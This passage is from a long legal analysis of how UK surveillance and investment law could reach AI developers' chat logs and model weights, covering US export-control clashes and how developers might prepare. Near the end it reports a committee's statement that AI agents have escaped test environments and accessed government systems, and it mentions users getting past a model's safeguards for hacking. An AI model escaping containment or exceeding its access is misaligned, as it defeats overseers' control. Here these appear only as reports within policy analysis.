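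**Decryption notices.** Under Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, authorities that have lawfully obtained encrypted data, or are likely to, can order anyone who has the key to make the data readable. Suppose MI5 finds an encrypted copy of a developer's weights on a former employee's home server. It could order the employee to decrypt the file, or the developer if the developer's key would open it. The recipient can normally provide the decrypted file and keep the key, because a demand for the key itself requires special circumstances. A judge usually gives permission for the notice, but a minister can do so in some cases where an intelligence service obtained the data.

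A decryption notice applies only to files that the authorities have or are likely to get, so it cannot make a developer hand over any others. It also cannot make a company redesign a product, so it would not have given the Home Office what it wanted from Apple. It is more useful against individuals, such as a researcher whose locked laptop the police have seized. Refusing to comply is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or five in a national security case. The notice can require secrecy but does not do so automatically.

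**Investment controls.** The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister examine deals that may threaten national security, and block them or impose conditions. It covers deals for assets as well as companies, and its examples of assets include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. It could therefore cover a licence to use a model's weights. In 2022, the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

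The minister can use the Act only when someone gains control of a company or an asset, or plans to, so it gives no power over a developer that simply trains a model and keeps it. The minister cannot reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind because the Act reaches back only to deals completed since November 2020. A new transfer of DeepMind's research to California might fall under the Act, even between companies in the same group, if it gave the recipient more control over the research than it had before.

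While examining a deal, the minister can demand relevant information, which might include technical documents about a model. An order could restrict access to the weights or require certain research to stay in Britain. Its conditions must address the risk that the deal creates, so the minister could not approve a foreign investment on condition that GCHQ received a free copy of the model. A condition that let inspectors test whether the developer was protecting its weights would be much easier to justify. No Judicial Commissioner takes part, but the parties can challenge the decision in court. The government publishes a notice of each final order, though it can leave out sensitive details, so uses of this power are more likely to become public than uses of the others.

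## Secrecy, enforcement abroad and conflict with US law

OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind has an American parent, so any of them that received a British notice might also have to obey orders from the US government. The notice would be secret, and the company might not be free to discuss it even within its own corporate group. A British court could enforce some notices against a company in California but not others, including the kind most relevant to model weights.

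### Who can know about a notice

Under section 255(8) of the Act, a company that receives a technical capability notice or a national security notice may not disclose "the existence or contents" of the notice without the Secretary of State's permission. The same ban applies to anyone "employed or engaged for the purposes of that person's business", which includes engineers, executives, contractors and probably outside lawyers.

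Section 255(8) bars a company that receives a notice, and its staff, from telling "any other person" about it. Read strictly, this would stop an engineer from mentioning the notice to a colleague. That can't be right for the staff who have to carry it out, because a company can comply only through them. On a more workable reading, they can share the information within the company as far as compliance requires. The section also has no express exception for lawyers, although Apple evidently took legal advice and brought a case.

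A parent company is a separate legal person, so it counts as "any other person" on either reading. What London staff can tell colleagues in California therefore depends on which company the minister gave the notice to.

| Who wants to know | If the British subsidiary received the notice | If the American parent received it |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary's directors | Yes | Only with permission, unless they also work for the parent |
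| The parent's executives and board | Only with permission | Yes |
| A security team that the parent employs | Only with permission, unless the team also works for the subsidiary | Yes, as far as compliance requires |

A director of the British subsidiary may also sit on the parent's board. That director can know about the subsidiary's notice but would break the disclosure ban by mentioning it at a board meeting in California. If another board member asked whether any government had access to the London systems, the director could not give a full answer.

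The parent's security team is a more practical problem. Suppose the notice requires the subsidiary to build a system that sends customers' data to an agency, and the team sees encrypted files leaving for an unfamiliar address. If nobody can explain the transfers, the team will probably treat them as a break-in and shut the system down. The subsidiary would do better to ask the minister early for permission to tell a few named people, and the minister would have good reason to agree. If the team already protects the subsidiary's systems, the subsidiary could also argue that the team's members are "engaged" for its business, so it can tell them without permission.

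Other companies in the Alphabet group employ DeepMind's staff. If DeepMind Technologies Limited received a notice, the ban on disclosing it would bind the people who work on its research, and they could not tell their employer about it.

Disclosing an interception warrant can be a crime under the Act, punishable by up to five years in prison, but the Act creates no such offence for disclosing a notice. To keep a notice secret, the minister has to ask a civil court for an injunction, which is of little use once the notice has been disclosed.

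### What Apple could tell Washington

The ban has no exception for a company's own government. Shortly before the September 2026 hearing in the Apple case, Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal about what Apple had told Congress. Their letter, which Carmichael and colleagues quoted in the judgment, stated that Apple had asked the British government for permission to discuss the issue in more detail with the executive branch and Congress. Britain allowed Apple to brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but explicitly prohibited it from discussing the issue further with Congress.

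This account comes from the two politicians, though the judges accepted that Britain had let Apple speak to senior members of the administration. If the account is right, a British minister decided which American officials Apple could complain to about a British order. The Home Office may have preferred that Apple speak to the administration because a vice president can settle a dispute in private, while members of Congress can hold hearings about it.

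Newspapers had already reported the notice when Apple made its request. A company whose notice had not leaked would need the Home Office's permission to seek outside help in opposing the notice. Section 255 sets no test for permission, so the minister would have wide discretion to refuse, although the company could complain to the Tribunal.

### Enforcing a notice abroad

Under section 253(8), the minister can give a technical capability notice to a company outside the UK and require it to act, or not act, in other countries. The minister can deliver the notice to the company's principal office in the UK or, if it has none, to any place in the UK where it does business. The minister can also deliver it electronically, so a developer can't avoid a notice by closing its London office.

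Every recipient must comply with its notice, but the minister can take a company abroad to court only over the kinds of notice listed in section 255(11).

| What the notice supports | Court enforcement against a company in the UK | Court enforcement against a company abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Interception, targeted or bulk | Yes | Yes |
| Requests for communications data under Part 3 | Yes | Yes |
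| Bulk acquisition of communications data | Yes | No |
| Equipment interference, targeted or bulk | Yes | No |

In an emergency law in 2014, Parliament had already claimed power over foreign companies for interception and communications data. In 2016 it did not extend court enforcement against companies abroad to hacking.

Section 255(10) applies the same limits to the duty of secrecy and to the freeze on changes during a review. An American company with a notice covering only equipment interference would break British law by publishing the notice, but the minister could not use section 255 to get an injunction to stop the company.

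A notice can support several kinds of warrant at once, which may give the government a way around the limits on enforcing hacking notices abroad. Section 255(11) applies to a notice that "relates to any of the following", and the list includes interception warrants but not hacking warrants. On a literal reading, a minister who added one interception obligation to a hacking notice would make the whole notice enforceable abroad. The company would answer that Parliament is unlikely to have left hacking out if a minister could bring it back so easily. The company probably has the better argument, although the wording does not rule out the government's.

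The government would gain little by winning this point, because courts can enforce the separate duty to help with a hacking warrant only against a person in the UK. A British court might therefore order an American company to build a system but have no power to make the company use it.

Even where the Act allows enforcement abroad, a British injunction has limited force in California, because American courts do not normally enforce foreign regulatory orders. But a British court can fine a company for contempt and seize its property in Britain, so developers would have more to lose by defying an injunction as they invest more in offices around King's Cross.

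### Weights held by a parent or a subsidiary

A demand for stored model weights would rely mainly on equipment interference powers, so the limits on enforcement abroad matter a great deal. The result depends more on which company can copy the weights than on where they are stored.

Suppose an American parent keeps its model weights in Iowa, and only its own staff in California can approve copying them. The minister could give the parent a notice covering equipment interference, and the parent would have a legal duty to comply. If it refused, the minister would have no clear way to enforce the notice in court, since a London office probably does not put the parent "in the United Kingdom". The government would have to rely on the parent wanting to stay on good terms with it.

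The position changes if a British subsidiary runs servers in Hertfordshire and can export a copy of the weights on its own. If the subsidiary is a telecommunications operator, a court could enforce both the notice and the duty to help carry out a warrant. The subsidiary could still object that the Act does not require a company to help take its own secrets. Arguing that its parent owns the model would help little, because the test under the Act is what the operator can practicably do, not who owns the intellectual property.

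Many London offices probably fall between these two cases, with staff who can run a model stored in America but cannot download it. The minister could give the British subsidiary a notice aimed at the parent's weights, and a court could enforce it because the subsidiary is in the UK. But the subsidiary would have to ask its parent to change the access controls, and it would need the minister's permission to explain why.

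Even a subsidiary that can download the weights might lose that ability, because the freeze during a review binds only the company that received the notice. The parent could tighten its access controls during the review for ordinary security reasons, without knowing that a notice existed, and neither company would have broken the freeze.

### The data access agreement

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids American providers from giving foreign governments the content of customers' communications. British police used to ask the US government to obtain this content for them, which could take many months.

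The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets the United States make agreements with other countries so that American law does not prevent American companies from complying with those countries' orders. The UK signed the first agreement in October 2019. It took effect in October 2022 and lasts five years unless the two governments extend it. British authorities can now send an order directly to an American company, whose duty to obey still comes from British law. The US Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that Britain had made more than 20,000 requests in the first two years, nearly all of them under the Investigatory Powers Act.

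The agreement covers the content of communications, data that a company stores or processes for a user, records about either, and subscriber details. An order must concern serious crime, which means an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Britain may not intentionally target an American citizen or permanent resident, an American company, or anyone in the United States.

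Chatbot conversations fit these terms well. If the suspect in the London kidnapping is British and uses an American chatbot, the police can get an interception warrant and send it to the company under the agreement. If the suspect is an American citizen living in London, the agreement does not apply, and the police would normally have to go through the US government to get the chats.

Model weights generally fall outside the agreement, because a developer does not store its own model on behalf of a user. Britain also could not target American companies, including American developers. One exception might be a British start-up that keeps its weights on servers rented from an American cloud company. The cloud company would then be storing the weights for a user, and the police could demand them in a case of serious fraud, for example.

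The agreement also does not support technical capability notices. Under the CLOUD Act, such agreements can neither require companies to be able to decrypt data nor stop them from decrypting it. A notice requiring an American company to keep its users' chats readable therefore has a legal basis only in British law.

### US export rules on model weights

US export controls can require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. They can also apply when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export".

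In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the announcement did not repeal it. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, so for a time companies had to consider a control on weights that nobody was enforcing.

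Commerce ended this uncertainty on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including export classification 4E091, which covered model weights. Since then, no general rule has required a licence specifically for model weights. An American developer can normally copy its model to a data centre in Hertfordshire, subject to wider controls on matters such as weapons and military intelligence.

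Using a model from abroad has traditionally been even less restricted. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce long held that no export took place when someone abroad used software on an American server without being able to download it or receive any code. On that view, a researcher in London receives an export by downloading the weights of a model in Iowa, but not by querying it. The November rule narrowed this position mainly to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from using advanced chips in foreign data centres.

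However, Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The government does not publish the letters. In June 2026 Commerce used one to restrict AI models.

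### The 2026 restrictions on American models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order by letter. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

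The government was apparently worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It published its statement on the day it received the letter. Section 255(8) would have prohibited it from publishing anything similar about a British notice.

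According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was apparently the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The paper adds that Commerce treated remote use of the model as something it could license, despite the department's earlier advice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

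On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June in a letter that expressly covered deemed exports (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). For two weeks, the original order barred Anthropic's non-American researchers in London from using their employer's newest models.

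The US government also influenced releases without formal orders. DW reported that it had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

In September the restrictions reached the British government's own testers at the AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from the institute. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before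 UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that it wanted the US government to review the models first.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) identified the model as Claude Mythos 5.1.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. Developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had not responded to Reuters. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, wrote that the change also covered Google DeepMind's models and followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

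Butcher called the September decision an order, but Reuters described it as a request, which a company can legally refuse. None of these reports mentioned an export control letter, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have complied simply to avoid a quarrel with the White House.

The episode also showed that Britain's access to new models under voluntary agreements depends partly on the US government. If the US government stopped the tests, a minister would have a stronger case for compulsion, but would be using it against American companies whose own government had told them not to cooperate.

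### When the two governments' orders conflict

A technical capability notice rarely conflicts directly with American law, because it only requires a company to be able to assist with warrants. Conflict usually comes later, when a warrant requires the company to hand over information.

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, wrote to large technology companies including Alphabet. He warned that weakening Americans' encryption to satisfy a foreign government might break US law, particularly if a company had promised its customers stronger protection. A company under a secret notice could not tell its customers why it had changed the product, but it could withdraw its promise, or withdraw the feature as Apple did in Britain.

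Under the Act, an operator abroad that is served with an interception warrant has to take only reasonably practicable steps to comply, and legal restrictions in its own country count in deciding what is practicable. Suppose GCHQ wants a foreign diplomat's chats with an American chatbot to learn about a trade negotiation. Because no crime is involved, the data access agreement would not apply, and US law would normally prohibit the company from handing over the chats. The company could reasonably argue that it did not have to comply.

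The duty to comply with a notice, in section 255(9), has no such qualification, although the minister may consider foreign law before giving the notice. A company that expects a conflict therefore needs to raise it during the consultation or refer the notice back for review.

Model weights could produce a much sharper conflict. Suppose the US Commerce Department sends an American developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, requiring a licence to share a new model with any foreigner. The Home Secretary then gives the developer a notice, and GCHQ serves an equipment interference warrant for the weights. The developer would almost certainly obey US export law, because deliberately breaking it can lead to up to 20 years in prison, while the British duties probably can't be enforced against a company in California.

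A British subsidiary with its own copy of the weights in Hertfordshire would have a harder choice. Commerce's letter to Anthropic covered transfers within a country as well as exports, so a similar letter could prohibit the subsidiary from giving the weights to GCHQ even though they were already in Britain. The subsidiary might argue that a letter to its parent did not bind it, but the parent could still be at risk. A British court could enforce the notice and the warrant against the subsidiary. When a party to a civil case objects that producing documents would break another country's law, English judges weigh the actual risk of prosecution rather than automatically excusing the party, and they might take a similar approach here.

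The company could apply to Commerce for a licence, but the application would have to explain who wanted the weights, so the company would need the Home Secretary's permission to tell Commerce about the notice. The Home Secretary could refuse, but would then be asking a court to make the subsidiary risk prosecution while preventing it from seeking the licence that would remove the risk. If the Home Secretary agreed, the US government would learn of the demand and could block it by refusing the licence.

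## How likely a notice to an AI developer is, and how developers can prepare

A large chatbot company could well receive a technical capability notice covering its British users' conversations in the next few years, and may already have one. A notice aimed at model weights or unpublished research is much less likely, mainly because the government has easier ways to find out what a model can do.

### Testing by agreement

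The government has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The most specific commitment on access is in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) from DSIT, then the British technology department. The memorandum promises the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models. The agreement is with Google LLC in California and runs for 36 months, until about December 2028. A separate research agreement, described in the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, includes work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

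The other two agreements are looser. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* mentions sharing data on how people use AI across the economy. Both companies have gone further than this wording requires. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, reports that in 2025 they worked with the institute and its American counterpart to test their safeguards, and gave the testers "deep system access".

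All three agreements are "voluntary, not legally binding", so a developer can stop cooperating at any time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to compel access and would need legislation to get it. They say the interruption requested by the White House in autumn 2026 lasted 17 days. According to Stan, a senior US official gave Politico this reason for the request: "Because they're American companies". That reason would also apply to any future model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

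### What ministers asked of developers in late 2026

On 12 October 2026, the day after newspapers reported that access would resume, the government announced measures against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models after work with developers and the US government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, asked developers to listen when their scientists warn of serious dangers, to investigate unexpected behaviour, and not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control. The government also began looking at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

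In a speech that day, Narayan promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to legislate "wherever necessary". This is a weak basis for predicting a surveillance order because Narayan was speaking about protecting the public from dangerous AI, although "every power", read literally, includes the Investigatory Powers Act.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a broader appeal on 30 November, in the week after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham thought the attackers had probably used AI tools. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. He also proposed four principles for an international agreement:

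- people can control AI systems, and can tell when one is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of malicious users

Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The institute had warned him in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

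A technical capability notice would do little to achieve any of this. It cannot make a company publish its safety tests, report an accident or delay a release. The notice would also be secret, which would fit badly with a public campaign for openness.

### The case against a notice

Technical capability notices are a good legal fit for obtaining conversations but a poor one for anything else. To get model weights, the Home Office would have to establish that a company must help an agency take the company's own secrets. The company would probably be American, and it is unclear whether British courts could force it to comply.

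People who want the government to have compulsory access to models are asking for new laws. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access for testing (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the law. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Ministers would have less reason to ask Parliament for this power if they thought existing notices already let them do so.

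Ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the government had focused on growth, although it had taken important steps on national security risks. OpenAI has named regulation as one reason for pausing its main computing project in the country. A developer that received a demand for its weights could respond by moving researchers abroad, and other developers would follow if they found out.

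A notice to an AI developer might well leak. The first notice to Apple leaked within about a month and caused a diplomatic dispute, although it concerned only a storage feature that most customers had never turned on. A demand for an American company's most valuable technology would probably anger the US government more. The Home Office would also risk losing the voluntary testing that already gives the government much of what it needs to know about new models.

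### The case for a notice

The Home Office gave Apple a notice despite the government's wish for investment, and reportedly tried again after backing down. This weakens any argument that it would be too cautious to confront a large American company.

The lack of any known notice to an AI developer is also weak evidence that none exists, because recipients are not allowed to disclose notices and only Apple's has been officially confirmed. Ministers previously kept the bulk surveillance directions under section 94 secret for 17 years.

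The government's interest in AI models is growing. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, warned that countries risk losing control over their security if they fail to master AI, according to the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to GCHQ for both attack and defence. The government's pilots with frontier AI have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its systems. If the best models became essential to this work, ministers would be less willing to let an American official decide whether Britain could use them.

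This argument supports a national security notice better than a technical capability notice, but the developers most likely to have such a model are American, and a national security notice probably couldn't be applied to them. The government could usually buy access to the model instead.

There is, however, a strong case for expecting a notice that covers conversations. People tell chatbots about their plans, health and crimes, so detectives have an obvious reason to ask for the records. The Home Office reserves notices for companies that receive repeated requests, and the developer of a chatbot with millions of British users is likely to become one. The notice could just require the company to hand over readable chats quickly and reliably, without redesigning any encryption. It would therefore cause much less controversy than the notice given to Apple, and the company might accept it without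 going to court.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Some evidence would be public even if the notice itself stayed secret.

| Evidence | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ministers ask Parliament to add models or research to the 2018 Regulations | The Home Office plans to use notices for developers' own assets |
| A chatbot company withdraws a privacy feature only in Britain and does not explain why | It may have received a notice about users' conversations |
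| OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures showing very few British data requests | A notice about conversations is unlikely for now |
| Parliament gives the government a power to test models | Ministers have less need of a notice to get access |
| A leading developer refuses tests and Parliament has given ministers no such power | Ministers have a stronger reason to try a notice |

The first would be the most informative, because both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the change. The Home Office could still try to obtain model weights by relying on the words "any other information", but a cautious department would probably want clearer authority first.

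The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law has proposed that the Home Office let companies publish the total number of notices they receive. Totals would help outsiders a good deal without revealing what any notice required. A company that has never received a notice can also say so, since the duty of secrecy binds only recipients. If it later stopped saying so, readers could infer that it had received one. But a court might treat a deliberate omission as unlawfully disclosing the notice.

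### What built-in access does to security

In 2024 American officials discovered that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American phone and internet companies. The White House later put the number of American companies breached at nine. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had reached systems used for this purpose. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cyber security agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The hackers had also stolen many customers' call records and listened to the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

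Wiretap records are especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because they can reveal which of its spies the FBI is watching. A month after the announcement, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. A broad reading of section 253 would let a British minister forbid that kind of protection.

Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence that wiretap systems give hackers a way in. The hackers first got in through ordinary weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and they would have found plenty to steal without the wiretap systems. Vodafone Greece shows the danger of built-in interception tools more directly. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated interception software that the manufacturer had built into the network's switches and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

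Defenders of lawful access reply that good design can limit the risk. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the GCHQ specialists who wrote about hacking in 2018, suggested that a messaging company could silently add a police officer to a suspect's chat. The encryption would stay intact, and no government would hold a master key. According to Martin, they also argued that the details of such a scheme would probably become public anyway, and that criminals would not simply switch services. Critics answered that users could no longer trust an app to tell them who was in a conversation, and that a hacker who took over the mechanism could also add a listener.

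After the Apple ruling, the British government's spokesperson told Martin that the government "never has direct access to a company's communications systems or data". This helps prevent misuse by officials, because the company sees each demand, but it does little to stop hackers. The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into American phone companies that also ran their own wiretap systems.

These arguments apply differently to the two things a notice might require from an AI developer. A chatbot company can usually read its users' chats already, so a system for handing over a few of them adds a modest risk. The company has to restrict who can use the system, record every search, and keep the list of targets away from most staff.

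A system for exporting weights would be far more dangerous than a wiretap, because a hacker who copies a model keeps it, while one who takes over a wiretap loses access when the company discovers the intrusion. Developers limit how fast data can leave their servers to give themselves time to notice a theft, and a fast route built for an agency would remove much of that protection. The thief might also be an AI system. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. If a developer has to hand over its weights once, copying them onto an encrypted drive under supervision would be much safer than building a permanent export system.

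### Whether security plans cover a friendly government

The best-known study of this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to steal a model and defined five levels of security, ranging from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

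RAND's scale measures attackers' skill and resources. GCHQ would rank near the top if it hacked a developer, whether or not Britain was an ally. But the scale has no separate level for a government that uses a legal order. Skill would hardly matter then, because the company's own staff would unlock the servers.

The leading developers' published plans also focus on theft. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends levels from RAND's scale for its most dangerous models. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but excludes the most sophisticated state attackers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires stronger protection for weights as models become more capable. None of these plans treats a lawful demand from an allied government as a separate category of threat.

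This is understandable, because a company that intends to obey the law would normally give such demands to its lawyers rather than its security team. Calling Britain a threat would also be awkward for a company that wants to work with its government. But this division of work leaves a gap, because a lawful copy of the weights gives a hostile state another place to steal them from. Developers could address the gap without calling any government an enemy by planning for every event that creates a copy outside their control.

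RAND also concluded that no developer could yet reach the highest level of security, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A London developer might therefore need GCHQ's advice to protect its weights from China while also planning for a demand from the agency.

### Keeping weights out of reach

A developer has most freedom to prepare before it receives any notice, because it can then change its systems without telling the government.

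The simplest precaution is to keep model weights out of Britain. A British subsidiary cannot copy files it does not have, and its American parent is harder for a British court to reach. The developer then cannot run its models in British data centres. Some hospitals, banks and government departments want suppliers to process their data in the UK, so the developer would lose their business or have to serve them with a less valuable model. Keeping every copy in America also leaves the company more exposed to orders like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026.

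As a compromise, the developer could use sealed hardware in Hertfordshire, sending only encrypted weights there and keeping the keys abroad. It would release the keys only to machines that prove they are running approved software. Staff in Britain could then operate the data centre without being able to copy the model. This takes a lot of engineering, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections on such hardware when they had physical access to it.

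Restricting who can export weights is less disruptive, and most developers should do it anyway. RAND recommended keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. If nobody in London can download a model, a British subsidiary can truthfully tell the Home Office that it has no practicable way to supply one. Most researchers would lose little, because they can train and study models through remote tools. The restriction would mainly slow engineers who need to move models between data centres or repair a system in an emergency.

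A company can also require people in more than one country to approve any export of its model weights. Suppose six senior engineers, two each in London, California and Toronto, each hold part of a digital key, and any three of them can approve an export. The two in London cannot export the weights by themselves or block an export that the other four want. The same is true of the two in California, so the arrangement also protects against an American order.

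This does not work with only two countries. If staff in both must approve an export, either group can block it, so an order to the staff in one country could stop the company from moving its own model.

Shared approval has a legal weakness because its protection depends on who receives the notice. If the minister gives the notice to a British subsidiary, the engineers abroad can refuse to approve an export that their London colleagues are not allowed to explain. But if the notice goes to the parent company that employs all six, the parent has a duty to comply and can instruct them to approve the export. Shared approval would then protect the weights only if the parent was willing to defy the notice.

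None of these measures protects users' conversations, which are the more likely target. The best protection is to delete them, but users would lose their history, and the company would find it harder to investigate people who use its chatbot to plan crimes. A shorter retention period might be a better compromise, although a company with a notification notice would probably have to report the change first.

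### Responding to a notice

A company that waits for a notice before preparing will lose time. It should agree with the Home Office who would receive one, choose lawyers who can handle secret material, and keep an up-to-date estimate of what different demands would cost and which could endanger its systems. It would need all this at the consultation stage, when it can still persuade the minister to narrow the notice or drop it.

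If that fails, referring the notice for review has few drawbacks compared with the alternatives. It can delay the building work by up to six months and gives the company a hearing. The main drawback is the freeze, because six months is a long time for a developer that releases new products every few weeks. The company would therefore do better to refer only the parts it really objects to, and to finish any planned security work before the notice arrives.

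Litigation is slower and its results are uncertain. Apple first sued in early 2025 and is still waiting for a full hearing. A claim does not automatically suspend a notice, though the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can make temporary orders while it considers the case. The government's wish for secrecy might give a company some bargaining power. Martin reported the Tribunal's observation that ministers can withdraw from a case or settle it rather than confirm a notice. But ministers would feel little pressure to do so if the judges agreed to hear the case in private or on assumed facts.

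The most drastic response is to withdraw a service. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warned that companies might offer British users a less secure version of their products or leave the country. Apple chose the less secure version and lost little by it, because its customers kept their phones and ordinary iCloud storage. A chatbot company could similarly drop a private mode in Britain and keep the rest of its service.

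Closing the whole chatbot would be much more expensive than a withdrawal like Apple's. The Home Office would also be more likely to object, because closing a chatbot would reduce the data available to the police, while Apple's withdrawal increased it. The freeze could prevent the company from closing the chatbot during a review. Leaving the market before any notice arrived would remove the strongest reason for treating the developer as a telecommunications operator, but the developer would lose all its British customers to avoid a demand for weights that it will probably never receive.
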